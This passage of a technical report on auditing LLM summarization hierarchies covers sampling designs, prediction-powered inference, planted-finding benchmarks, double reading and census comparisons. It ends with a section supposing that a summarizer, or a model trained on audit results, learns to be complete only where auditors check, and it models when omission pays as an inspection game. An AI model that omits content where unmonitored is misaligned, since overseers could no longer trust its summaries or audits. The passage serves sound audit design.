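| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test, which covers only the unread documents, gives a recall estimate of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%, mainly because the lawyers had wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents. Forrest recommends sampling all three groups every time.

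The size of the drop comes from the assumption that 40% of the rejected documents were relevant. At 4%, recall would be 67%. Forrest also advises plaintiffs, who usually gain from stricter tests, but he cites real cases too. In five comparisons from a 2024 study that Grossman co-wrote, the elusion-based method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the software reported 100% recall because a sample of its discards contained nothing relevant, while an expert's blind review of a sample from the full collection put recall at 64%. Even without the expert's review, the 100% figure was unjustified, since finding nothing relevant in a sample of n discards only supports an upper limit of 3/n on the share of discards that are relevant. Forrest reports that the courts in two large cases, over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin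 prices, have rejected validation by elusion test alone.

The auditor should sample from all 10,000 leaves. Sampling only the 9,700 that the final report doesn't cite would be the equivalent mistake in a leaf audit, because a summarizer can cite a document for one fact and omit a decisive one from the same page.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarize asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Each summary covers one transcript, so there is only one layer, but checks of these summaries show how much depends on what counts as a failure.

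In the pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers with the summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. A check of sampled decisions found similar quality in both groups, though the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in any wider rollout.

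All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found a higher error rate than in the pilot. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts the sample at 203 summaries, of which 22% failed. At a second stage, the specialists examined 56 summaries and 30 failed, which is 15% of the original 203.

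*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the criteria for failure from a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a consistency score of 2 or below. Relevance, one of the five criteria on their form, measures whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail. A very incomplete summary might still fail because a specialist considers it useless, but one that reads well and orients the caseworker can pass even if it omits a decisive fact.

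So the 22% is not an omission rate, and it isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, which did count missing information. The tool may have become worse, or the specialists may have applied a different standard.

According to Illingworth, 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 of the 203 unexplained. If the specialists drew the 203 at random, the 45 failures imply a true failure rate of about 17% to 28%, with 95% confidence. If all 19 had also failed, the observed rate would be 32%.

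The width of the confidence interval depends almost entirely on the number of summaries checked. A random sample of 203 would be about as informative for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, and it is large enough to establish that failures are common. The criticism that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of the summaries is therefore less serious than it sounds. The 0.3% is also uncertain, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and the total of about 70,000 is estimated from the monthly number of cases.

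The sample of 203 summaries is much too small for detecting rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 500 summaries had only a 33% chance of appearing in the sample, although it would affect about 140 of 70,000 claimants. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the specialists would have to check about 1,500 summaries and recognize the fault each time. If the fault is a missing fact, they would also need a form on which a missing fact counts as a failure.

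## Concentrating the audit on high-risk sources

A random sample rarely contains an omission when only 5 leaves in 10,000 have one. An auditor who has some idea where findings get lost can read more leaves there. Stratified sampling lets the auditor do this and still draw conclusions about the whole collection.

### Sampling at different rates

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before drawing anything, the auditor divides the leaves into groups, called *strata*, so that each leaf belongs to exactly one.
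2. The auditor decides how many leaves to read in each stratum.
3. A random number generator draws that many leaves from each stratum.
4. The auditor weights the results to make up for the different sampling rates.

Suppose the auditor in the running example puts 500 leaves into a high-risk stratum and has about 42 hours, enough to read 250 leaves. The auditor draws 200 from the high-risk stratum and 50 from the other 9,500, and finds two omissions, both in the high-risk stratum. Two omissions in 250 leaves is a rate of 0.8%, or 80 omissions if applied to the whole collection. That estimate is far too high because the auditor deliberately sampled more heavily where omissions were likely.

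The usual correction is the *Horvitz-Thompson weight*, which is 1 divided by a leaf's chance of selection. A high-risk leaf had a chance of 200/500, so each omission found there counts as 2.5, and the estimate is 5. A leaf from the other stratum had a chance of 50/9,500, so one omission found there would count as 190 and raise the estimate from 5 to 195. Over many repetitions these estimates average out to the true number, but a single estimate can be far off. If some leaves have no chance of selection, the estimate leaves out their omissions, and no weight can correct for this.

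### Precise estimates and worst cases

How the auditor should split the 250 leaves depends on the purpose. For the most precise estimate of the total, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + …),

where n is the total sample, N_h the number of leaves in stratum h, and S_h the standard deviation of the outcome there. For a yes/no outcome with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If four of the five lost leaves are in the high-risk stratum, the calculation looks like this:

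| Stratum | Leaves | Lost | Standard deviation | Leaves × standard deviation | Leaves to sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 500 | 4 | 0.089 | 44.5 | 78 |
| Other | 9,500 | 1 | 0.010 | 97.5 | 172 |

A high-risk leaf is 76 times as likely as another leaf to have an omission, but the rule puts more than two thirds of the sample outside the high-risk stratum because the large stratum contributes most of the uncertainty about the total. An auditor who only wants to find an omission should instead draw all 250 leaves from the high-risk stratum.

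| Allocation | High-risk leaves | Other leaves | Chance of finding an omission | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 13 | 237 | 12% | 14 leaves |
| Neyman | 78 | 172 | 50% | 9 leaves |
| All high-risk | 250 | 0 | 94% | No estimate for the whole |

Neyman's rule improves on the proportional sample, but a standard error of 9 is still larger than the true total of 5. The rule also requires the standard deviations, which the auditor has to guess or estimate from a pilot sample.

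The US Internal Revenue Service audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious-looking returns to collect the money, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one sample could serve both purposes. Selecting the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered money well but substantially biased the estimates of average underpayment. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias, but was not guaranteed to eliminate it. Their own method gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and applies Horvitz-Thompson weights, which removes the bias but makes the estimates more variable.

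### When the risk model is wrong

The 94% in the table comes from multiplying the chances that the sample misses each of the four lost leaves in the high-risk stratum:

1 − (250 × 249 × 248 × 247) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497) ≈ 94%.

A sample of 250 from all 10,000 leaves would find at least one of the five omissions only 12% of the time. With a checker that catches 36.9% of omissions, as the single prompt did in the test with clinical notes, the chance drops to 4.5% for this sample and 56% for the targeted one.

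If the risk model is wrong and all five omissions lie outside the high-risk stratum, the auditor will find none of them in the targeted sample, however good the checker is. The result will be as clean as for a complete report, but it provides no evidence about the other 9,500 leaves. The auditor therefore has to draw part of the sample at random from all the leaves.

| Drawn from the high-risk stratum | Drawn from all leaves | Chance of a find if 4 of 5 omissions are high-risk | Chance of a find if none are |
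|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 94% | 0% |
| 200 | 50 | 87% | 2% |
| 150 | 100 | 77% | 5% |
| 0 | 250 | 12% | 12% |

Choosing 50 of the audited leaves at random lowers the chance of detecting an omission by about six percentage points if the risk model is right, and raises it very little if the model is wrong. Random selection is mainly useful for revealing a much larger failure. If a worse hierarchy had lost decisive evidence from 300 low-risk leaves, 100 randomly chosen leaves would include at least one of those 300 about 95% of the time.

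The auditor can therefore size the random sample by deciding what failure rate outside the high-risk stratum would be intolerable to miss. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 3% takes about 100 random leaves, and ruling out 1% takes about 300. A fixed percentage of the audit is a poor substitute, since 20% means 50 leaves out of 250 but 1,000 out of 5,000. The random sample also gives some protection against a summarizer that learns which strata the auditor targets.

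### What makes a leaf risky

A leaf can deserve extra attention because a summarizer is likely to drop its content, or because losing that content would be harmful. Some of the usual warning signs are better supported by evidence than others.

One sign of risk is that a leaf contradicts the summary of its branch, as the laboratory's letter did in the water utility's file. The medical multi-agent systems sometimes suppressed a correct minority view, so conflicts of this kind do get lost. A program can compare every leaf with the summary above it, and contradictions may be easier to detect than omissions. In the test with clinical notes, general judges were much better at detecting altered facts than missing ones. But a leaf can only contradict a summary that covers the same subject. A report on cold-weather failures may not conflict with a summary that never mentions cold weather.

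The main reason to check claims with a single source is that a finding is much less likely to disappear if it also appears in another branch. Most single-source claims are trivial, however, so having only one source is a more useful sign when combined with another.

The best evidence for treating tables as high-risk comes from the call-center study, in which summaries covered names, numbers and other entities far less well than content overall. Phone calls contain no tables, so we are inferring that numbers in documents are omitted in the same way as numbers in speech. The evidence for footnotes is weaker still. The same study found that models give too much weight to the start of a call, which may or may not mean that they neglect the bottom of a page.

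Unusual language or format is the risk factor with the least evidence behind it. A scan without readable text will cause trouble, but that does not show how often a summarizer mishandles a letter in dialect or an oddly formatted spreadsheet. These features are easy to detect, though, so an auditor can put sources that have them in a separate stratum and measure the omission rate there.

High stakes are different because they make a loss more serious but not more likely. Auditors in other fields have long sampled more heavily where errors would be more serious. Financial auditors often give each account a chance of selection proportional to its reported dollar value. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a similar method for elections, in which a batch of ballots is more likely to be selected if it could contain a larger error. A document has no recorded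 dollar value, so the leaf auditor needs a substitute, such as a higher sampling rate for safety complaints and letters from regulators.

### Using a risk score without trusting it

Instead of sorting leaves into a few strata, an auditor can have a model give every leaf a risk score, but the audit's conclusions need to hold even if the scores are poor. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem for company accounts. An AI system predicts what fraction of each transaction's value is misstated, but its accuracy on this year's books is unknown. The auditor wants to estimate the misstated share of the total value to within a set margin while checking as few transactions as possible.

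The auditor draws transactions one at a time, weights each result by its chance of selection, and keeps a range of plausible values for the misstated share. To narrow the range, the auditor runs an imaginary gamble against each possible value, on terms that would be fair if that value were true. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor rules out a value once the gamble against it reaches that multiple. The resulting range has 95% confidence regardless of how the auditor sets the chances of selection or when the auditor decides to stop.

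Shekhar and colleagues use the scores in two ways. The first is to sample in proportion to value times score, which the auditor can do if every score is known to be within, say, 10% of the truth. A leaf audit can't meet that condition. Nearly all leaves have no omission, so their scores would have to be exactly zero, and the auditor would already know which leaves have omissions.

The other way is to use a *control variate*, which needs no such knowledge. The auditor adjusts each result according to whether the drawn transaction had an unusually high or low score, and uses earlier draws to estimate how large the adjustment should be. If the scores are unrelated to the misstatements, the adjustment shrinks towards zero. In simulations, highly correlated scores greatly reduced the number of checks needed, and poor ones had little effect. However, every simulated transaction was at least slightly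 misstated, so the simulations were very different from a collection in which 9,995 of 10,000 leaves are fine.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a more general method, which gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. For an average, it works as follows:

estimate = average prediction for all leaves + average of (truth − prediction) in a random sample.

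The second term corrects the model's systematic error. For example, the pipeline checker from the clinical notes would flag about 271 of the 10,000 leaves, so its average prediction would be 2.71%. Suppose a random sample of 300 leaves includes 8 flagged ones, and a person who reads all 300 finds no omission. The correction is −8/300, or −2.67%, which lowers the estimate to 0.04%, or about 4 leaves.

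This estimate is close to the true number of 5, but only by luck. If the sample had included 10 flagged leaves, the estimate would have been −62. The estimate's standard error is about 93 leaves, compared with 13 for an estimate that ignores the checker. A poor checker can therefore make the estimate much less precise, although it doesn't bias it.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a factor chosen to minimize variance. The best factor here would be about 0.004, so the checker's predictions would have almost no effect on the estimate. The checker can still help an auditor choose which leaves to read.

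Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the original PPI formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976, and that PPI++ also matches an established survey method. The guarantee comes from the random sample, so it doesn't depend on the model's quality. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that PPI++ can also be written as a control variate, the technique Shekhar and colleagues use.

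Mozer also warns against using one correction for groups in which the model makes different errors. Suppose a checker overstates the omission rate by 5 percentage points in one branch and by 1 point in another. A shared correction shifts both estimates equally, so a false difference of 4 points remains however many leaves the auditor reads. The auditor has to correct each branch separately. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) corrects each stratum separately in this way. In its simulations with two strata, the intervals were narrower than with PPI++, and choosing the sample size for each stratum well helped further when the model's errors varied more in one stratum than in the other.

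#### Sampling where the model is unsure

Another approach is to sample more heavily from the leaves on which the model is least certain. But a leaf about which the model is confidently wrong then has a very small chance of selection, and a very large weight if the auditor draws it. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, therefore mix score-driven and uniform sampling, using more uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are unreliable. In large samples, the best mixture is at least as precise as either method alone. Across three text-annotation tasks using GPT-4o's own confidence scores, which are often too high, the mixture was essentially never worse than uniform sampling.

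An auditor can use this to set the random share from data. Li and colleagues recommend a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two selection chances, but it never selects a leaf to which the score gives a zero chance. A linear mixture, which takes a weighted average of the two chances, leaves every leaf some chance. It was less precise in their survey test but is safer for an audit that must be able to find unexpected omissions.

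Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared sampling methods in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, and their results suggest trying simple methods first. They took sets of AI answers that people had already rated, hid the ratings, and revealed only those for the answers each method sampled. Their reference method sorted answers into ten strata by automatic score, sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, and used only the human ratings for the estimate. Without the score strata, mean squared error was up to almost three times as high. Adding the best possible linear correction to the reference method reduced its error by only 1.00% to 5.27%.

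Using the scores to decide how many answers to sample from each stratum was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, the results ranged from 49.5% less error to 71.7% more. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top stratum were close to 1, so the method cut its sample there from 25 answers to 5, although people had judged only 77% of the answers in that stratum to be properly supported. An adaptation of the method by Li and colleagues beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple reference for only four.

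Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. This is sensible for estimating a fairly common outcome, but it would be little better than a plain random sample for finding five omissions in 10,000 leaves.

### Checking close votes and disagreements

Two studies from 2026 use disagreement among models to decide what to check. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate when close votes are worth checking. Nine simulated workers vote yes or no, and each is wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases they share flawed evidence, which raises their error rate to 80% or 90%. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict in about a quarter of the cases. The table shows the share of wrong final verdicts for each way of choosing those cases.

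| Cases checked | Worker error with flawed evidence: 80% | Worker error with flawed evidence: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Largest expected gain | 7.93% | 6.73% |

When the flawed evidence misleads 90% of the workers, checking close votes does worse than checking at random, because many of the errors are unanimous. A unanimous verdict is wrong 24.28% of the time, compared with 10.00% in the milder case. The best policy is then to check unanimous votes first. But this policy depends on knowing all the error rates, which a real auditor would have to estimate. The study also ran no language models.

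Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested real models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several models solve the same problem, and a program merges their reasoning into a tree that branches wherever they disagree. An auditor model then compares the branches at those points. On four benchmarks, this method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On grade-school math problems where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, the auditor recovered 65.35% of the correct answers, compared with 34.65% for a model that solved the problems again and 6.70% for a judge that read the full solutions.

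On a set of harder competition problems, the method beat the judge by only 81.82% to 72.73%, which would fit 9 and 8 correct answers out of 11. Its gain over majority voting also shrank to less than one point with the strongest model tested. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do little if all the models make the same mistake.

Unanimous error is a particular problem in a summarization hierarchy. If step 1 drops the only report of a cracked valve, the summaries that reach step 2 may agree perfectly, so comparing them with each other will not lead an auditor to the missing report. The auditor can still find it by comparing the summaries with their source documents.

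### Risk models that share the summarizer's blind spots

Comparing summaries with the leaves may not be enough if the model making the comparison resembles the summarizer. A model that gives little weight to three failed cold starts will leave them out of a summary and, when used as a risk model, will give the report a low score. In that case the omissions concentrate in the leaves scored as low-risk, and the targeted audit does worse than a random one.

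This objection has some support. The top stratum in the comparison by Liu and colleagues shows how confident scores can direct checks away from the answers that need them. When Liu and colleagues made the automatic judges' probabilities less extreme, error fell in 20 of 27 configurations. Krishnamaneni and Kurni consider a verifier that is always wrong when the workers share flawed evidence. With workers wrong 80% of the time in those cases, checking every verdict gives an error rate of 11.80%, compared with 11.57% without checks.

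The auditor can reduce the problem by relying partly on features that require no judgment of importance, such as file type, the number of tables, or the amount of text a program could extract. Using a model from another family may also help, although models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes.

The IRS offers another useful precedent by training its main risk model on random audits and leaving out those it selected for risk. A model trained on targeted audits would mostly learn about the kinds of cases auditors already suspected.

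None of this proves that a particular risk model works. If the collection has five omissions, a random sample of 100 leaves has only a 5% chance of including one, so even a badly mistaken model can go undetected for years. The auditor can test the model much faster by checking the scores it gives to leaves already known to contain omissions.

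## Planted findings and double reading

To estimate a survival rate, an auditor needs many decisive findings. At the running example's rate of 20 per 10,000 leaves, collecting 300 natural ones would mean reading 150,000 leaves, about 25,000 hours of work. The auditor can instead write 300 findings, put them into the sources, and count how many reach the final report. If all 300 do, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the loss rate for findings like the planted ones at about 1%. If 225 do, the 95% interval for the survival rate runs from about 70% to 80%, compared with 53% to 89% for the 20 natural findings.

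### Designing a planting test

1. Write findings that match real ones in style, length and position. For the generator reports, the auditor could take a genuine failure report and change the site, the fault and the numbers.
2. Vary how unusual the findings are and how many leaves corroborate each one.
3. Insert them into a copy of the collection and keep a list.
4. Run the pipeline unchanged, with the same prompts, model and length limits.
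5. Look for each finding in every layer, using the leaf audit's definition of survival.
6. Delete the copy, so that no decision rests on an invented finding.

A planted finding has to fit the rest of its document. If a table shows three failed starts and the next paragraph says that every unit passed, the test measures how the summarizer handles contradictions. Editing a document without introducing contradictions takes work, as Fox and colleagues found when they tried to delete facts from clinical notes.

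Planting all 300 findings at once would also change the test. In the running example, only about 4% of step-2 summaries cover a decisive leaf. With one plant in each of 300 batches, more than 60% would, and a summarizer higher up might report failures that it would have ignored as isolated cases. It's better to plant one finding at a time and regenerate only the four summaries above it. For 300 findings, that means 1,200 summaries, about 11% of the work of building the hierarchy. Regenerating only those four isn't enough if the summarizer also reads neighboring summaries for context, as the one for novels did.

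Corroborated plants, which put two copies of a finding in different branches, can test this report's earlier assumption that the copies drop out independently. If they do, both should disappear about 6% of the time. If 15 of 100 planted pairs disappear, the losses are probably correlated. But splitting the plants into groups makes each estimate less precise, since even a group of 100 with no losses only supports an upper limit of 3% on the loss rate.

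Some auditors will want to plant invented findings in the live collection, to test the system exactly as people use it. They then have to remove each plant from its leaf and regenerate every summary above it before anyone uses the report. Deleting the invented sentence from the final report isn't enough, because the plant may have displaced a real finding from a lower-level summary.

### Benchmarks built on planted findings

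*Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind from Salesforce. The researchers used language models to invent about 62 specific facts, or "insights," on a topic and write 100 documents around them, totaling roughly 93,000 tokens. They made ten such collections. A system then had to answer a question about one subtopic in bullet points and cite the documents behind each point. Each expected insight scored 100 if the answer covered it fully, 50 if partially and 0 if not at all, and the coverage score was the average.

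With all 100 documents in its input, Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2% and GPT-4o 66.1%. Two people who wrote ten summaries from only the relevant documents averaged 74.5%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and several features made the task easier. Each insight appeared in at least five documents, while the findings most at risk in a hierarchy appear in one. The prompt also told the system how many bullet points to write. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their documents, which never refer to each other, probably contain artificial signals that simplify the task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which reused the 92 tasks with smaller collections, notes that longer summaries tend to score higher. An auditor should therefore compare summarizers only at the same length.

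*DRBench* (2025), from ServiceNow and several Canadian universities, applied the idea to simulated companies. It has 100 research tasks with 1,093 insights to find. To plant one, a model outlines a file such as an email, chat or spreadsheet, inserts the insight, and fills the rest with realistic but irrelevant text. Other files contain distractors, which are plausible statements that don't help answer the question.

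| System | Access to files | Insights recalled | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRBench's agent with GPT-5 | Through company apps | 36.5% | 93.4% |
| DRBench's agent with GPT-5 | Direct | 38.9% | 92.2% |
| Gemini | Direct | 40.9% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5) | Direct | 42.0% | 93.0% |

The last column averages a model's ratings on six criteria, including completeness. So a report could get nearly perfect ratings from a model and still lack more than half of the insights.

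The recall figures aren't survival rates, because these agents search for material instead of summarizing everything, and the scoring is strict. One agent reported that 85% of a grocer's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts but got no credit because it left out "as of Q2 2024." Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and may well recall more.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer systems, but neither measures how often findings survive a stack of summaries, so an auditor who wants that rate still has to plant findings in the stack. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) plants errors in source documents, such as a footnote that contradicts the body text, and gives 70 tasks to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The errors resemble the laboratory's letter in the water utility's file, but the benchmark tests whether the agent handles them correctly.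 Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, measured how much of a subject 16 agents covered, and the best reached 57.04%. They derive the expected content from Wikipedia instead of planting it, and give the agents only a question, so an agent may miss a point because it never came across it.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

For decades, airports have planted known targets for human inspectors to find. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea further back, to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the added image, so that it can't hide a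 real weapon.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners who score well on planted images also catch real prohibited items. They had four years of data from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item.

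The absolute scores were less trustworthy than the ranking. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the planted images, and that share rose to around 90% over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. In an earlier study they cite, screeners at an international airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

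They also found that a reliable score needs many plants. At first, about 100 per screener were enough to separate stronger from weaker screeners with a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison. By the last half-year, 189 were needed because most screeners were by then scoring close to the maximum. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended pooling data and using a large library of items representative of the real threats.

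For a leaf audit, this suggests trusting planted findings more for comparisons, such as between two prompts or layers, than for the survival rate itself. Planted findings can also help the people who read leaves stay attentive when real findings are rare. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no plant.

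### Are planted findings too easy?

The airport evidence supports the main objection to planting, that planted items are easier to notice than real ones. In a hierarchy, even a small difference would compound. Suppose that planted findings survive each step 97% of the time and real ones 93%. The test would show an overall survival rate of 89%, suggesting that about 2 of the 20 decisive findings are lost, when the true number is 5.

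The auditor can look for such a gap by comparing the survival rate of plants with that of the real decisive leaves found so far. If 95% of plants survive but only 15 of 20 real findings do, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the true survival rate for real findings were also 95%, 15 or fewer of the 20 would survive only about 0.3% of the time. Three or four real findings are too few for the comparison to reveal much.

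An auditor can also make plants harder to recognize. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), which generates the records of fictional companies, uses a program that searches for signs of artificial text. Across 23 companies, the share of records the program flagged fell from 55.2% to zero. An auditor could likewise ask a person or a model to pick the plants out of a mixed set, then rewrite the ones that stand out. But a score of zero shows only that this detector found nothing, and a summarizer might still recognize plants by some other feature. Even if plants pass as real, an auditor can still plant only the kinds of findings that come to mind.

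### Estimating what two readers both missed

Double reading uses real findings instead. Two people read the same leaves separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how much both missed. Suppose reader A finds 12 decisive items, reader B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. B found 8 of A's 12, or two thirds. If B finds two thirds of all decisive items, then B's 10 imply a total of 15. Between them the readers found 14, so about 1 is on neither list. In general,

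N ≈ (n_A × n_B) / n_AB,

where n_A and n_B are the lengths of the two lists and n_AB is the number of shared items.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish entering a Danish fjord, and Lincoln did so independently in 1930 for waterfowl. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

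The simple formula is unreliable for small numbers. If two readers produce identical lists, it implies that they missed nothing, even if each list has only two items. For two readers who both look for everything, Webster and Kemp derive a better estimate of the number missed:

(n_A − n_AB + 1)(n_B − n_AB + 1) / n_AB.

Here the formula gives 5 × 3 / 8, or about 1.9 missed items, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the readers could easily have missed none or four. Estimates from larger lists are more precise. In a medical literature review, one author found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, with 171 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 4 missed papers, in addition to the 271 they found.

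The readers must first agree on which items are decisive. If one reader wrongly lists an item that the other doesn't, the overlap looks smaller and the estimate is too high.

The result describes the readers more than the hierarchy. A found 8 of B's 10 items, so A's sensitivity is about 80%. B's is about 67%. An auditor can use these figures to decide how many leaves to sample. But in the running example, two people would each have to read about 7,500 leaves to come across 15 decisive ones, so double reading is more practical in a high-risk stratum.

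### Readers who miss the same things

The calculation assumes that every item is equally easy to find and that one reader's success doesn't depend on the other's. Suppose the leaves also contain ten cold-weather failures that neither reader considers important. The counts are still 12, 10 and 8, and the estimate is still 15, but the true total is 25.

Milder dependence also causes problems. In the next table, A always finds 12 of the 20 decisive items and B always finds 10, so only the overlap between them changes.

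| Shared items | Correlation between readers | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both | True number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

As the readers become more alike, they miss more items, but the estimate of how many they miss falls. Dependence can also make the estimate too high, as when A concentrates on safety and B on cost, so they find few of the same items.

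Two language models probably belong far down this table. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree on the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors, since one Google model and one Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These studies measured wrong answers, and overlooked findings may be more or less correlated.

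In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but the gap between 84.3% and 98.4% is a good reason to investigate every item that either reader finds, not only those both find.

Pairing a model with a person probably gives more independence than pairing two models. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of results from people and models that had screened papers for a literature review. Of 316 papers verified as eligible, seven appeared in only one set, which people had produced in every case. The comparison can't count eligible papers missing from all nine sets, because nobody checked those for eligibility.

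### The census and its second count

The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) uses the same method on a national scale, and has checked its census with follow-up surveys since 1950. Interviewers now ask a sample of people where they lived on census day, and the Bureau matches the answers to the census. The matching shows who was in the census only, the survey only, or both (Congressional Research Service, *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census*). This is in effect a forward check, where the census corresponds to the final report and the survey to the leaf audit.

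For 2020, the survey put the net national error at −0.24%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports much larger errors for some states, from an undercount of 5.04% in Arkansas to an overcount of 6.79% in Hawaii. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) argues that a count with a nearly correct total but such differences between states could be less equitable than one that missed 1% or 2% of people everywhere. Netting errors makes even less sense for a summary, because an invented finding does not make up for a lost one.

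Demographic analysis, which estimates the population from birth and death records, migration data and Medicare enrollment, also provides an outside check on the census's survey. PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census* reports a net undercount of children under five of 2.79% based on the survey and 5.4% based on demographic analysis. Dependence between the census and the survey would produce a gap in this direction, because parents who leave a baby off the census form may leave it out of the survey interview too. Other errors could contribute, as could the survey's slightly narrower population. The Census Bureau's page of survey results and research includes work on reducing the bias from dependence, called "correlation bias."

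A leaf auditor has no birth records but can use planted findings for a similar purpose. If the auditor plants findings in the leaves that both readers examine, the share that both miss directly measures how often they miss the same item, without assuming that the readers are independent. If the readers together find only 70% of the plants, then their 14 real findings suggest a total of 20 rather than 15. That correction is still too small if the plants are easier to find than the real items.

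## Summarizers that adapt to the audit

Random samples, planted findings and double reading all measure how a summarizer works now. Their results stop being valid if the summarizer, or someone who supplies its documents, responds to the audit. A contractor who writes summaries may want to hide something. A model trained on audit results may learn, even without intent, to be complete only where someone checks, because training reinforces whatever scored well. The author of a leaf may also word it so that even an honest summarizer will omit its content. A supplier could then disclose a failed test without the decision-makers hearing of it.

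### When omission stops paying

Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Suppose a summarizer gains G from an omission that nobody detects, loses F if the auditor catches it, and gets 0 for a complete summary. The auditor checks a given leaf with probability q, and the checker has sensitivity s, so an omission comes to light with probability q × s. Its expected value to the summarizer is

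G × (1 − qs) − F × qs.

Omission stops paying when this becomes negative, which happens once

q × s > G / (G + F).

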